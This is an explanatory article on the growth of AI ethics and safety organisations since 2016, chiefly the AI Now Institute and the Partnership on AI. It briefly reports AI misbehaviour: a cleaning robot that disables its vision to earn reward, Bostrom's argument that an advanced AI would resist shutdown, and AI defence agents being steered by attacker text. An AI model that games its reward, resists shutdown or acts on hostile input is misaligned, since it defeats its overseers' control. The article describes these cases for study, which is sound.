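# The AI Now Institute and the growth of AI ethics and safety organisations since 2016

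## Why did so many AI ethics and safety organisations appear after 2016?

The AI Now Institute is a research institute in New York that studies the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google launched it at New York University in November 2017. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, its subjects were to include civil rights, biased data, safety, and labour and automation.

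From about 2015, researchers, technology firms, donors and later governments set up dozens of institutes, partnerships, campaigns and laboratories, including AI Now, with the stated aim of making AI fair, accountable or safe. These organisations differ considerably in which risks concern them and how they respond.

### Ethics, safety and governance

AI ethics is work on the moral and social effects of AI systems, chiefly present ones such as discrimination, surveillance and harm to workers. For example, an employer might use a program to sort job applications. Such programs usually rely on machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from a large set of past cases. If past managers favoured people like themselves, the rule will favour the same kind of people. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report from the National Science and Technology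 Council, describes this case and a less obvious one from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a website uses a model to weed out false names. Invented first names are often unique, so the model learns to treat unique names as suspect. Members of a small ethnic minority have first names that few other users share, so the model rejects more of their real names. This happens because the minority is small, even though the data are accurate and nobody intended it.

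AI safety is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious accidents, enabling serious misuse or escaping human control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that the White House report quotes at length, uses a cleaning robot as its example. Suppose the makers reward the robot whenever it sees no mess. It can earn the reward by cleaning or by disabling its vision. Researchers call the latter reward hacking. This is a nuisance in a household robot, but the larger worry is that far more capable systems could find similar loopholes.

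AI governance covers the laws, standards, company rules and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. For example, legislators wrote road-safety rules for human drivers, so someone has to decide what the manufacturer of a driverless car must prove, and to whom, before the car goes on the road. Ethics groups and safety groups both work on governance.

The National Science and Technology Council considered fairness and safety closely related at a technical level, since in both cases engineers try to prevent unintended behaviour and gather evidence that they have succeeded. But the people who took up the two subjects drifted apart. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers and found that ethics researchers focused on injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers focused on risks they anticipate from growing capabilities.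 An organisation's vocabulary often shows which side it comes from. On OpenAI's website, "safe" and "safety" reached nearly 700 mentions in the peak year, while "ethics" stayed in single digits, according to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026).

### The foundings, from 2000 onwards

The oldest of these bodies is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian group that began in 2000 under another name and later worked on how to control machines smarter than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dates from 2012. (An existential risk is one that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.) On the ethics side, danah boyd of Microsoft Research founded Data & Society in New York in 2014, going by the tenth anniversary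 given in its *Organizational Strategy* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI and other technologies, began the same year.

Then the pace picked up:

- **2015:** OpenAI, in December, as a nonprofit laboratory.
- **2016:** the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set up together; the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley; the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge.
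- **2017:** the AI Now Institute.
- **2018:** the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford and the Stanford Center for AI Safety. The two main conferences on AI ethics also started that year.
- **2019:** Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

These years produced most of the famous organisations, but relatively few of the safety groups now at work. The lists behind *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a tally of organisations working on AI safety, have 115 entries. Of these, 19 date from 2015 to 2019 and 85 from 2020 or later, including 50 from 2023 onwards, after ChatGPT had made the technology widely familiar. The comparison somewhat understates growth in the earlier years, because lists drawn up in 2025 will miss many groups that had already closed. A few organisations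 also appear twice. Even so, the increase around 2016 looks more like the start of the growth than its peak, at least for safety organisations.

### What the founders were reacting to

The underlying cause was the success of deep learning, a form of machine learning that passes data through many layers of simple units. Early layers pick up simple patterns, and later layers combine them into more complex ones. Around 2010, large data sets, better algorithms and faster computers came together. The best program's error rate on a popular image-recognition test fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for people. The National Science and Technology Council noted that the pace of this improvement surprised experts.

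The worry began when companies put the method into their products. A trained model may have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers. Its developers can measure how often it is right, but they usually cannot give a simple explanation of why. One photo-captioning model did well in its accuracy tests and then captioned close-up pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla". As programs like that were being introduced into hiring and policing, their opacity began to look like a public problem.

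Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) raised a different fear. He argued that a machine able to improve its own design might quickly pass human intelligence. Its goals need not resemble ours, and almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. If so, the control problem has to be solved before such a machine exists. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces the intellectual roots of AI safety to this framing, which Bostrom shares with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. The book also sold well. In the forum thread *White House announces a series of workshops on AI* (2016), someone asked what had caused the sudden official interest, and another reader listed the book first among the causes, though this is only one person's opinion from the time.

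In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, too many to search through, so AlphaGo learned plausible moves from human games and then improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the win came a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible. He co-founded DeepMind and so is not a neutral source, but the image-recognition figures are consistent with his claim. To people inclined to worry about AI, the match suggested that progress could come much sooner than forecast. It also showed that a system could act in ways its audience did not understand. Google DeepMind says move 37 of the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and professional commentators thought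 it was a mistake until it helped AlphaGo win.

Two months later the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which became the ethics side's best-known case. It examined COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The score was right about 61 per cent of the time, but its errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0 per cent of Black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants lower risk.

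Courts were using COMPAS scores in sentencing. In Wisconsin, a man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools agreed to a plea deal of one year in jail. After seeing his scores, the judge rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in prison. After an appeal hearing, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence originally without COMPAS.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected ProPublica's analysis. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a published rejoinder, also concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in the score. The dispute arose partly because "unbiased" can mean more than one thing. In a made-up example, groups A and B each have 100 people, of whom 50 in A and 25 in B will reoffend. A score flags 50 people in A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in B, of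 whom 12 reoffend. A flag is therefore right 60 per cent of the time in either group, which sounds fair. Yet the score wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in A who do not reoffend (40 per cent), compared with 8 of the 75 in B (about 11 per cent). Which kind of equality a court should want is a moral question that better programming does not settle. The dispute over COMPAS helped to make fairness a research topic with its own definitions and proofs.

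The White House held the first of its five public workshops on AI the day after ProPublica's article appeared. The workshops ran from 24 May to 7 July 2016 in Seattle, Washington, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York, and more than 2,000 people attended in person. Speakers on law and society repeatedly cited the ProPublica findings. One compared AI to a government agency, which the law gives power because of its expertise but constrains with due process and oversight. The speaker said nobody had worked out the equivalent for machines. The Pittsburgh workshop covered safety and control, and Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems*, spoke there. The workshops also covered job losses, and White House economists expected the heaviest effects on lower-wage work.

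The National Science and Technology Council did not expect human-level general AI for decades. It advised that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, partly because the sensible steps were nearly the same whether or not the fears were justified. But it did recommend research on longer-term capabilities, and for that reason MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the outcome "very promising". MIRI had spent years at the edge of the field, and its subject had now received at least some serious attention in a government document.

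The Future of Life Institute and OpenAI were both founded before AlphaGo's match and before COMPAS was widely known outside the courts, so neither event can explain their founding. The progress of deep learning and the debate around Bostrom's book are more likely explanations. AI Now is directly linked to 2016 because it grew out of a symposium that Crawford and Whittaker led as part of the White House series.

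People probably founded new organisations because existing university departments of philosophy and computer science had little room for work on AI ethics and safety. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) reports that, until quite recently, specialists in that subject worked at marginal institutions or pursued it on the side in other posts. Safety research grew up mainly outside universities. In 2016, someone who wanted to work full time on either subject often needed a new institution, and some donors were willing to fund one.

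### What the organisations produce

Most of the first-wave organisations, including AI Now, Data & Society and nearly all the university centres, produce research. The Partnership on AI brings together companies, academics and civil society groups (such as charities, unions and rights groups) to agree on shared guidelines. Those listed in its *Progress Through Partnership* include advice on hiring the workers who label training data (2021) and on releasing large AI models safely (2023). The Future of Life Institute and younger groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI, both founded in 2023, mainly campaign.

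Organisations that test AI systems appeared late because there were few general-purpose systems to test. METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute all date from 2023. Grants come from foundations, above all Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and also from the Future of Life Institute, which fits more than one of these categories. Finally, some organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build the technology that worried their founders. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter obliges its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

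| Organisation | Founding year | Legal form | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | US nonprofit | Research, now mostly advocacy |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 (closed 2024) | Part of Oxford University | Research |
| Data & Society | 2014 | US nonprofit | Research |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | US nonprofit | Campaigns and grants |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Nonprofit at first; now a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | AI systems |
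| Partnership on AI | 2016 | US nonprofit | Shared guidelines |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | Part of the University of California, Berkeley | Research |
| AI Now Institute | 2017 | University institute at first; now an independent US nonprofit | Research and policy proposals |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Public benefit corporation | AI systems |
| METR | 2023 | US nonprofit | Tests of AI systems |
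| AI Security Institute | 2023 | UK government body | Tests of AI systems |

### How large the field has become

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The same author's figure for 2022 was 400. The number of technical safety organisations grew by about 24 per cent a year between 2010 and 2025, and their staff grew by about 21 per cent a year.

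The tally is based on searches with Google and an AI research tool, followed by staff estimates from each organisation's website. For large companies, staff numbers were estimated from the amount of published research. Readers soon found errors in both directions. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 technical staff where the tally had 10, and pointed out that Chinese groups were largely missing. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed people worked on the relevant questions. The tally also includes AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which most people would classify as ethics organisations. It is believable as evidence that the field grew, though its totals could be well off.

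Nobody seems to have made a comparable headcount for ethics, so the nearest substitute is a count of documents. A 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues, as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. Mélanie Gornet and colleagues collected charters and manifestos for *Mapping AI Ethics* (2024), and Télécom Paris now lists 436 in the collection. But a charter is easy to write, and a company can publish one without employing anybody to act on it.

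*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) compared the two fields by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent because the conferences were also growing. Safety papers first outnumbered ethics papers in 2025. This result depends on a narrow definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems. A broader definition that included ordinary reliability research would have put safety higher throughout.

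## What does the AI Now Institute do, and how has it changed?

AI Now began as a university centre that studied how automated decisions affect people. Its current leaders later advised a US regulator, and it is now an independent policy organisation that focuses mainly on the power of the companies that build AI. Some of its early recommendations, especially those that relied on audits, are somewhat at odds with what it argues today.

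### From a White House symposium to a university institute

Crawford and Whittaker led the symposium at New York University (NYU) on 7 July 2016. According to the AI Now Institute's *2016 Symposium*, 100 experts attended a closed workshop during the day and a free public event in the evening. The organisers limited the discussion to the next five to ten years and to four subjects: inequality, labour, healthcare and ethics. This time frame excluded most of the questions that Bostrom had raised. NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) reported that Crawford told the audience the important questions were who would benefit most from AI systems, who would decide how they worked and who would face the risks. The institute still asks these questions, but its answers have become much more hostile to the industry.

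In 2016 Crawford and Whittaker both worked in the technology industry. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Microsoft's *Recap* (2016) described her as representing the company at the event. Whittaker led Google's Open Research group, which she had founded. Both still held these jobs when NYU celebrated the institute's launch on 15 November 2017.

NYU Tandon listed six of the university's schools as partners of the institute, including engineering, law, business and education. The American Civil Liberties Union was an outside partner. The advisory board included a justice of the California Supreme Court, the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (a civil rights law organisation) and the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. This mix followed from Crawford's reason for founding the institute. She thought people were treating AI in hospitals, schools and courts as a purely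 technical matter, when the work also needed lawyers, sociologists and historians.

### The early reports and the "black box"

In its early years, the institute held a symposium each year and published a report that reviewed recent research and made recommendations. The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) covered labour, bias and rights, three of the institute's four founding themes, and replaced the fourth, safety, with ethics and governance.

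The AI Now 2017 Report cited an estimate that machines could take over about a third of workplace tasks for most workers, but called for more attention to how software changes the balance of power at work. A company can use software to monitor and rank staff, who may never learn why the company hired or dismissed them. As an example of bias, the report described a language program that learns from 1990s internet text and links "female" with "receptionist". It also raised concerns about rights, noting that companies were using police body-camera footage to train image-recognition software. It criticised ethics codes because nobody enforced them.

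The first of the report's ten recommendations, which became the best known, was that core public agencies should stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. These agencies included those in charge of criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education. The recommendation covered software that agencies had bought or written themselves. At a minimum, the report called for the public to be able to audit, test and review such systems.

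This demand was narrower than a ban on machine learning, since an agency could presumably keep a complicated model if it opened the model to proper tests. Crawford said in an interview excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *AI Experts Want to End Black Box Algorithms in Government* that an agency could disclose how a system performed without publishing its code. She wanted people to have the same right to due process whether a human or a program had made the decision.

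The institute's evidence consisted mainly of individual failures. In its press release, the AI Now Institute (2017) cited ProPublica's work on COMPAS and a University of Pittsburgh Medical Center study of a system that sorted pneumonia patients by urgency but missed a major risk factor for severe complications. Cases like these show that a system can go badly wrong without its users noticing, but not how often this happens. Whittaker said she worried that the known examples were only the tip of the iceberg, which was reasonable, though she was guessing.

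The institute also acknowledged that nobody had yet developed standard methods for testing these systems. An agency that took the recommendation literally would have had to stop using its software until those methods existed.

Later annual reports moved further from the technical side. *AI Now Report 2018* (AI Now Institute, 2018) had sections called "Why Ethics is Not Enough" and "From Fairness to Justice", and others on lawsuits and organising. *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe et al., 2019) examined companies' use of AI to control workers, AI's effect on the climate, and affect recognition, which is software said to read emotions from faces. It also covered the growing movements to halt some uses of AI.

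### The algorithmic impact assessment

The institute's most concrete early proposal was the algorithmic impact assessment, a public review of an automated system's likely effects that a public agency completes before using the system. The institute first suggested it to New York City, whose mayor was about to appoint a task force on automated decisions. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) set out the full version in April 2018.

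Reisman and colleagues borrowed the idea from environmental law. US federal agencies must study how a proposed action would affect the environment and publish an impact statement. Reisman and colleagues accepted that these statements had not solved environmental damage, but thought the statements had made officials more careful and the public better informed. European data protection law already required a similar assessment for risky uses of personal data, but organisations did not have to share those assessments with the public, and outside researchers had no built-in role in them.

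One argument for the new procedure was that officials often did not know what they were using. A media law class at the University of Maryland asked all fifty states about the scores they used to predict reoffending, and the students sometimes had to explain to officials what a criminal justice algorithm was.

Suppose a city's welfare department wants to buy a program that scores benefit claims for fraud. The department and its figures are invented, but the steps of the procedure come from the proposal and begin before the department signs a contract.

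First, the department publishes its own definition of an "automated decision system". Too broad a definition would make staff assess even spell-checkers, while too narrow a one would let a vendor escape review by calling its product an advisory tool. A workable version might cover any tool or statistical model that estimates how likely a claimant is to have committed fraud. It should also cover how caseworkers use the score, since a sensible score can still do harm if staff treat it as proof.

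The department then tells the public the program's purpose, how many people it will affect, the rules for staff and the planned starting date. It must do this even if the program is a gift. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave the New Orleans police its platform for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed that the police were using it to predict crime, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

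The third step is a self-assessment, in which the department looks for errors, bias and other harms. Suppose 20,000 people claim benefits each year and 400 of them commit fraud. The program flags 1,000 people, of whom 300 committed fraud and 700 did not. The vendor can truthfully advertise 96 per cent accuracy, because the program classifies 19,200 of the 20,000 people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be 98 per cent accurate.

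The department also has to ask who those 700 people are. Suppose 5,000 of the claimants live in shared housing, and the program counts several claims from one address as a sign of fraud. These claimants are no more likely than others to commit fraud, but 400 of the 700 honest people flagged are among them. The program wrongly flags about 8 per cent of honest claimants in shared housing, compared with 2 per cent of other honest claimants.

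The department must then explain how it will respond. It might drop the address data, or forbid staff to stop a payment until a caseworker has checked the claim by hand. Reisman and colleagues wanted a detailed version of the assessment for experts and a plain summary for everyone else. They also wanted officials to talk to the people affected, in this case some of the claimants, before the formal consultation.

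Next, the department would write a plan to give outside researchers access once the program is running, for example within six months. In many cases researchers would need only the inputs, the outputs and simple information about the method. They need to see many decisions together because a single decision can look reasonable even when the overall pattern does not. Reisman and colleagues gave the example of New York's "stop and frisk" policing, where an explanation of one stop would not have revealed that more than 80 per cent of the people stopped were Black or Latino men. The department would keep a public log of who had access, and the researchers would publish their findings.

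Reisman and colleagues argued that a vendor has no good claim to trade secrecy over the existence of a system, its purpose or the results of the agency's assessment. At a minimum, they wanted the contract to make the vendor waive secrecy over testing and the system's effects on different groups. If the vendor refuses, the department can still choose another supplier, because it has not yet signed.

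The public then comments on the documents. A tenants' group might point out that the department has missed the problem with shared addresses. If the department ignores the group, or hasn't disclosed the program, people can complain to an oversight body or go to court. The department repeats the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, with a shorter update if little has changed.

The obvious weakness is that the agency writes the definition and assesses itself. Reisman and colleagues warned that officials could treat the whole process as a formality, so they included the right to challenge. Without that right, the department could publish a damning assessment and buy the program anyway. They say the public should be able to prevent the use of a system that fails the communities it affects, but they don't specify what standard a court or oversight body would apply.

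Paying for outside audits is another difficulty. Outside researchers might end up testing the government's systems for free, while auditors paid by the agency might come to share its interests. Reisman and colleagues suggested an independent oversight office with its own budget, or a fund to pay outside auditors. They also admitted that officials tend to see harms from the majority's point of view. In Corpus Christi, Texas, for example, an environmental assessment for a highway did not anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and the residents won a settlement of millions of dollars.

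Some governments took up the idea. Canada's requires a checklist-style version for its agencies, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*. The original proposal covered only public agencies, so it did not help people whose employer or bank used the same kind of software.

### Who builds the systems

*Discriminating Systems* (2019), by West, Whittaker and Crawford, turned to the people who make AI. It drew on a year-long review of existing research on gender, race and class in the field. Women made up 18 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences, 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google. More than 80 per cent of AI professors were men. Black workers made up 2.5 per cent of Google's whole workforce and 4 per cent of Facebook's and of Microsoft's.

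West and colleagues blamed the shortage of women and minority staff on conditions inside the companies, including harassment, unfair pay and biased hiring, which made people leave or stay away. The usual explanation was the "pipeline", meaning that too few women and minority students trained for these jobs, but West and colleagues argued that decades of work on the pipeline had brought no substantial progress. They wanted companies to publish pay by race and gender, report harassment claims, and tie executives' rewards to hiring and keeping under-represented staff.

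Their larger claim was that discrimination in the workforce and discrimination in the products are two versions of one problem, so nobody can fix one without the other. The evidence of discrimination in the workforce is good, although the figures are second-hand, mostly from company reports, industry surveys and journalism. The connection to the products is harder to establish. In the White House report's example of a website that rejects unusual names, a more varied team would probably be more likely to notice the fault, but the workforce statistics can't show how much more likely, and the fault itself occurs because people with such names are a small minority.

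West and colleagues also argued that developers should ask whether some systems should exist at all, such as software that claims to detect a person's sexuality or criminality from a photograph. A bias audit might well miss what is wrong with such a program, because the program could pass if its guesses were equally worthless for every group.

Whittaker worked at Google and helped to organise the walkout of November 2018, in which 20,000 employees protested against sexual harassment and inequality at the company. She left in July 2019.

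### The Federal Trade Commission, and independence

In November 2021 Lina Khan recruited three people from AI Now to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which she then chaired. The FTC enforces US competition and consumer protection law. Whittaker became Khan's senior adviser on AI. The other two senior advisers on AI were Amba Kak, who had been the institute's director of global policy and had a background in law, and Sarah Myers West, a research scholar who had studied the history and economics of the technology industry. The FTC put all three in an informal AI strategy group that worked with the agency's technologists and policy staff.

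Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) described the appointments as a probable sign of more regulatory attention to technologies such as facial recognition. They show that an important regulator valued the institute's expertise, but it is harder to tell whether the advice changed anything. Advisers do not vote on rules or decide which companies to sue, and Khan, who was already a prominent critic of large technology companies, might have done much the same without them.

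Whittaker's term at the FTC ended in September 2022, when she became president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. She remains AI Now's chief adviser. Kak and Myers West returned to the institute and now run it as co-executive directors. The institute lists 21 people, including advisers and fellows but not Crawford. Their posts include a data centre policy fellow, an EU policy fellow and a journalist in residence.

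The institute has operated independently since mid-2022 and is now its own nonprofit. It takes no money from corporate donors, including the technology companies it studies. Foundations fund it, generally to support its broad aims rather than particular projects. It says it does not let funders choose its subjects or influence its findings. Early backers included the MacArthur Foundation, which supported the 2017 report, and the Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder set up.

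The rule removes the most direct conflict of interest, and it probably costs the institute some money, since technology companies fund research on AI ethics. It does not cover foundations whose wealth came from technology. The institute also describes the rule as its current practice, so a future board could presumably change it.

### The turn to corporate power

In April 2023 the two directors published the institute's new programme, *AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023). It argued that reformers should concentrate on the companies behind AI and abandon some popular policies that did too little to address the imbalance of power.

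The AI Now Institute's *Compute and AI* explains that deep learning needs a lot of computing power by design, and that researchers have largely concluded that larger scale brings better performance. Demand for computing has therefore grown exponentially. Only a few companies can pay for this, and they also hold much of the data. Start-ups, universities and governments depend on these companies for the means to build AI, which lets the companies set prices and terms. They can also use their wealth and expertise to shape the rules. If this argument is right, correcting biased products one at a time will never be enough for regulators to catch up.

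The first part has good outside support. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* describes how a few private companies came to dominate AI research because they had more data, computing power and skilled people. The claim about political influence is harder to test, since companies sometimes lose political fights and a regulator may agree with them for its own reasons.

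Kak and Myers West wanted "bright-line rules", which forbid a practice outright so that nobody has to argue over each case, and structural curbs, which can include limits on what a company may own or combine. They also looked beyond legislation to workers' organising and other collective action. Their first priority was to make companies show that they are not doing harm, so that the public and regulators need not keep looking for it afterwards. In the welfare example, the vendor would have to show that its program treated honest claimants fairly before any city could buy it, whereas the 2018 procedure had left most of that work to the city.

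Kak made a similar point in August 2026 about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle accusations from 47 states and other US jurisdictions that it had deliberately made products addictive and harmful to children. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), she called the settlement the least Meta could do. But she said that fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and she wanted rules that deal with Meta's business model.

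The institute's view of audits had changed most. In 2017 it had asked for strong standards for auditing AI. Its *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), a chapter of the same landscape report, warned that governments and companies were building their rules around audits despite serious doubts about them. The chapter distinguishes between audits done by the company itself, by a contractor it hires and by an independent outsider. The first two kinds of auditor have an obvious incentive to be lenient. By then large consultancies such as PwC and Deloitte were developing auditing frameworks.

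These positions can be reconciled because the 2018 proposal made testing one step in a longer public process, in which people could object before the agency committed itself. Without the rest of that process, an audit lets a company say its system has been checked but does little for the public. Still, the institute had helped make audits respectable in its first years, and it later had to argue against how others were using them.

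*Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's 2025 landscape report, took the argument further. It presents AI as fundamentally a matter of concentrated power and says that nobody will be able to hold the industry properly accountable without confronting that power. It openly describes a fight against the industry's vision for AI. At the institute's launch in 2017, Crawford had spoken of the technology's "extraordinary potential upsides", giving lower energy consumption as her first example. By 2026 the institute was campaigning against AI data centres, which use large amounts of electricity.

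### Two objections

American companies and officials often reply that restraining the largest US firms would give China the lead in AI. This objection probably has the most political force, because it makes regulation look like a danger to national security. Kak and Myers West treat the argument as one of the industry's advantages, alongside data and computing power. In their view, talk of a race encourages governments to confuse the dominance of a few companies with national strength, and so to support companies they ought to restrain.

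The institute's concern about concentration has some unexpected support. The National Security Commission on AI, a US government body chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, concluded in 2021 that consolidation in the industry "threatens U.S. technological competitiveness", according to Brookings. A country with many AI companies may well be stronger than one with three or four. But this answers only part of the objection about competition with China. Requiring companies to prove their products harmless would slow some releases however many companies there were, and China might not adopt the same rule. Someone who thinks a small American lead is vital could accept everything the institute says about concentration and still oppose its remedies.

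Another difficulty is that many of the harms the institute first documented had little to do with giant companies. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, was far smaller than Google. A firm with ten employees could sell a bad fraud score to a welfare department, and breaking up the largest companies would not protect the claimants from it.

The institute can answer that a duty to prove a product harmless would also apply to small vendors, and that the big companies' lobbying power is a large part of why such duties are rare. This seems right, but it supports only the claim that concentrated power makes the remedies hard to get. That claim is more modest than the one in *Artificial Power*, and more convincing.

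### The work of 2026

The institute's recent output is broad, and much of it follows from the argument about power. Its safety and security research is the least expected part. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist, wants AI developers to use the established, rigorous methods of risk assessment. In comments to *Wired* in November 2026, summarised on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, she separated real safety concerns from claims about human extinction that she considers unsubstantiated. Her colleague Boyan Milanov told *The New York Times* in October that AI companies were responsible for failing to follow standard cybersecurity procedures.

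The institute has published steadily on these subjects. Its *Research* list includes two papers from 2024 on military AI, one from April 2025 on how weaker safety frameworks endanger national security, and one from November 2025 on the weakening of nuclear regulation to meet AI's demand for power. *Double Agents*, from July 2026, argues that AI agents used to defend computer networks magnify the risks. The general problem is that a program that inspects suspicious files has to read what attackers write, and it may also have permission to act on it. That month the institute and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, also published *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

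The institute's work on healthcare continues the labour theme of 2017. In April 2026 it published the second part of *Uber for Nursing*, a study of apps through which hospitals hire nurses for single shifts. Workers on such platforms are often independent contractors, so they may lack employees' protections. Katie Wells, a senior fellow, has used this research to explain how healthcare companies deploy AI. In June she testified before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections.

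Data centres have become another main subject for the institute. Its April 2026 policy toolkit sets out ways for state and local governments to stop what it calls rampant expansion. Data centres are a clever target because companies need land, electricity and usually a permit to build them, whereas they can train a model with very little outside scrutiny. Local officials therefore have some power over the industry even when Congress does nothing, and several have begun to use it.

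The AI Now Institute's staff now routinely testify before legislators. Its *Policy Brief* list includes testimony by Kak to Congress on data collection in October 2023, by Myers West to the Senate on algorithms and competition that December, and by Kak to the Senate on AI and privacy in July 2024. Other staff have testified to city councils, including Alli Finn in Philadelphia in October 2025 and Aashna Agarwal in New York City in October 2026. An invitation to testify is a sign of standing but weak evidence of influence, because legislators hear from many witnesses who disagree with one another.

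On 19 October 2026 the institute held the People's AI Assembly in New York with More Perfect Union, a media organisation that covers workers and corporate power. The speakers included the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, the writers Arundhati Roy, Naomi Klein and Karen Hao, and Lina Khan, who had hired the institute's leaders to work at the FTC five years earlier. The crowd spilled onto the balconies, according to summaries on the institute's press page. Mamdani said the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable, and he backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres.

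The first AI Now event had been a day of closed discussion among 100 experts, held in partnership with the White House and co-chaired by a Microsoft researcher. The assembly was closer to a political rally, which can put far more pressure on elected officials than a workshop can. But its best-known speakers were already critics of the industry, so it was unlikely to test the institute's arguments very hard.

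The *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), released on 13 November, shows the same change of manner. The institute opposed the bill, then before Congress, calling it a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry, meaning public help for the companies without an open rescue. It also argued that the bill would override the few powers that state, local and Tribal authorities have over large technology companies, and would greatly speed up data centre construction while giving ordinary electricity customers only token protection from the costs.

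The second objection matters most for the institute's strategy. Much of its recent work is meant to help states and cities act where Congress has not, and a federal law that removed their powers would make a good deal of it useless. The statement also said that voters had rejected the AI buildout in the previous week's elections. Some winning candidates had supported moratoria on data centres, but people vote for many reasons, so the result is at best a rough measure of what they think about AI.

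## What does the Partnership on AI do, and who decides?

The Partnership on AI is a multistakeholder body, meaning that it brings together companies, civil society groups and academics. Its members include many of the firms that AI Now wants to restrain and, according to the partner list in the Partnership's *Annual Report 2025*, AI Now itself. The Partnership cannot make anyone follow its guidelines, so its value depends largely on whether companies follow them voluntarily, which has been hard to establish.

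### Five founders or six

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the partnership in New York on 28 September 2016. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* traced it to about a year of conversations among research scientists at the five companies. The founders said they would not use it to lobby governments, at least for now. The partnership's co-chair, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, promised a "fiercely independent" organisation in Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. The founding companies were funding it but did not disclose how much they had pledged.

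The partnership had five founders and six original corporate funders. The sixth funder was Apple, which joined in January 2017, as Vanian reported in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group* (2017). Some accounts count Apple as a founder. VentureBeat (2020), for example, puts it among the companies that formed the partnership in September 2016. The confusion is understandable, because Apple was one of the six companies whose multi-year grants first funded the partnership. It had also been collaborating with the partnership since before the announcement, according to a statement quoted in Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI*.

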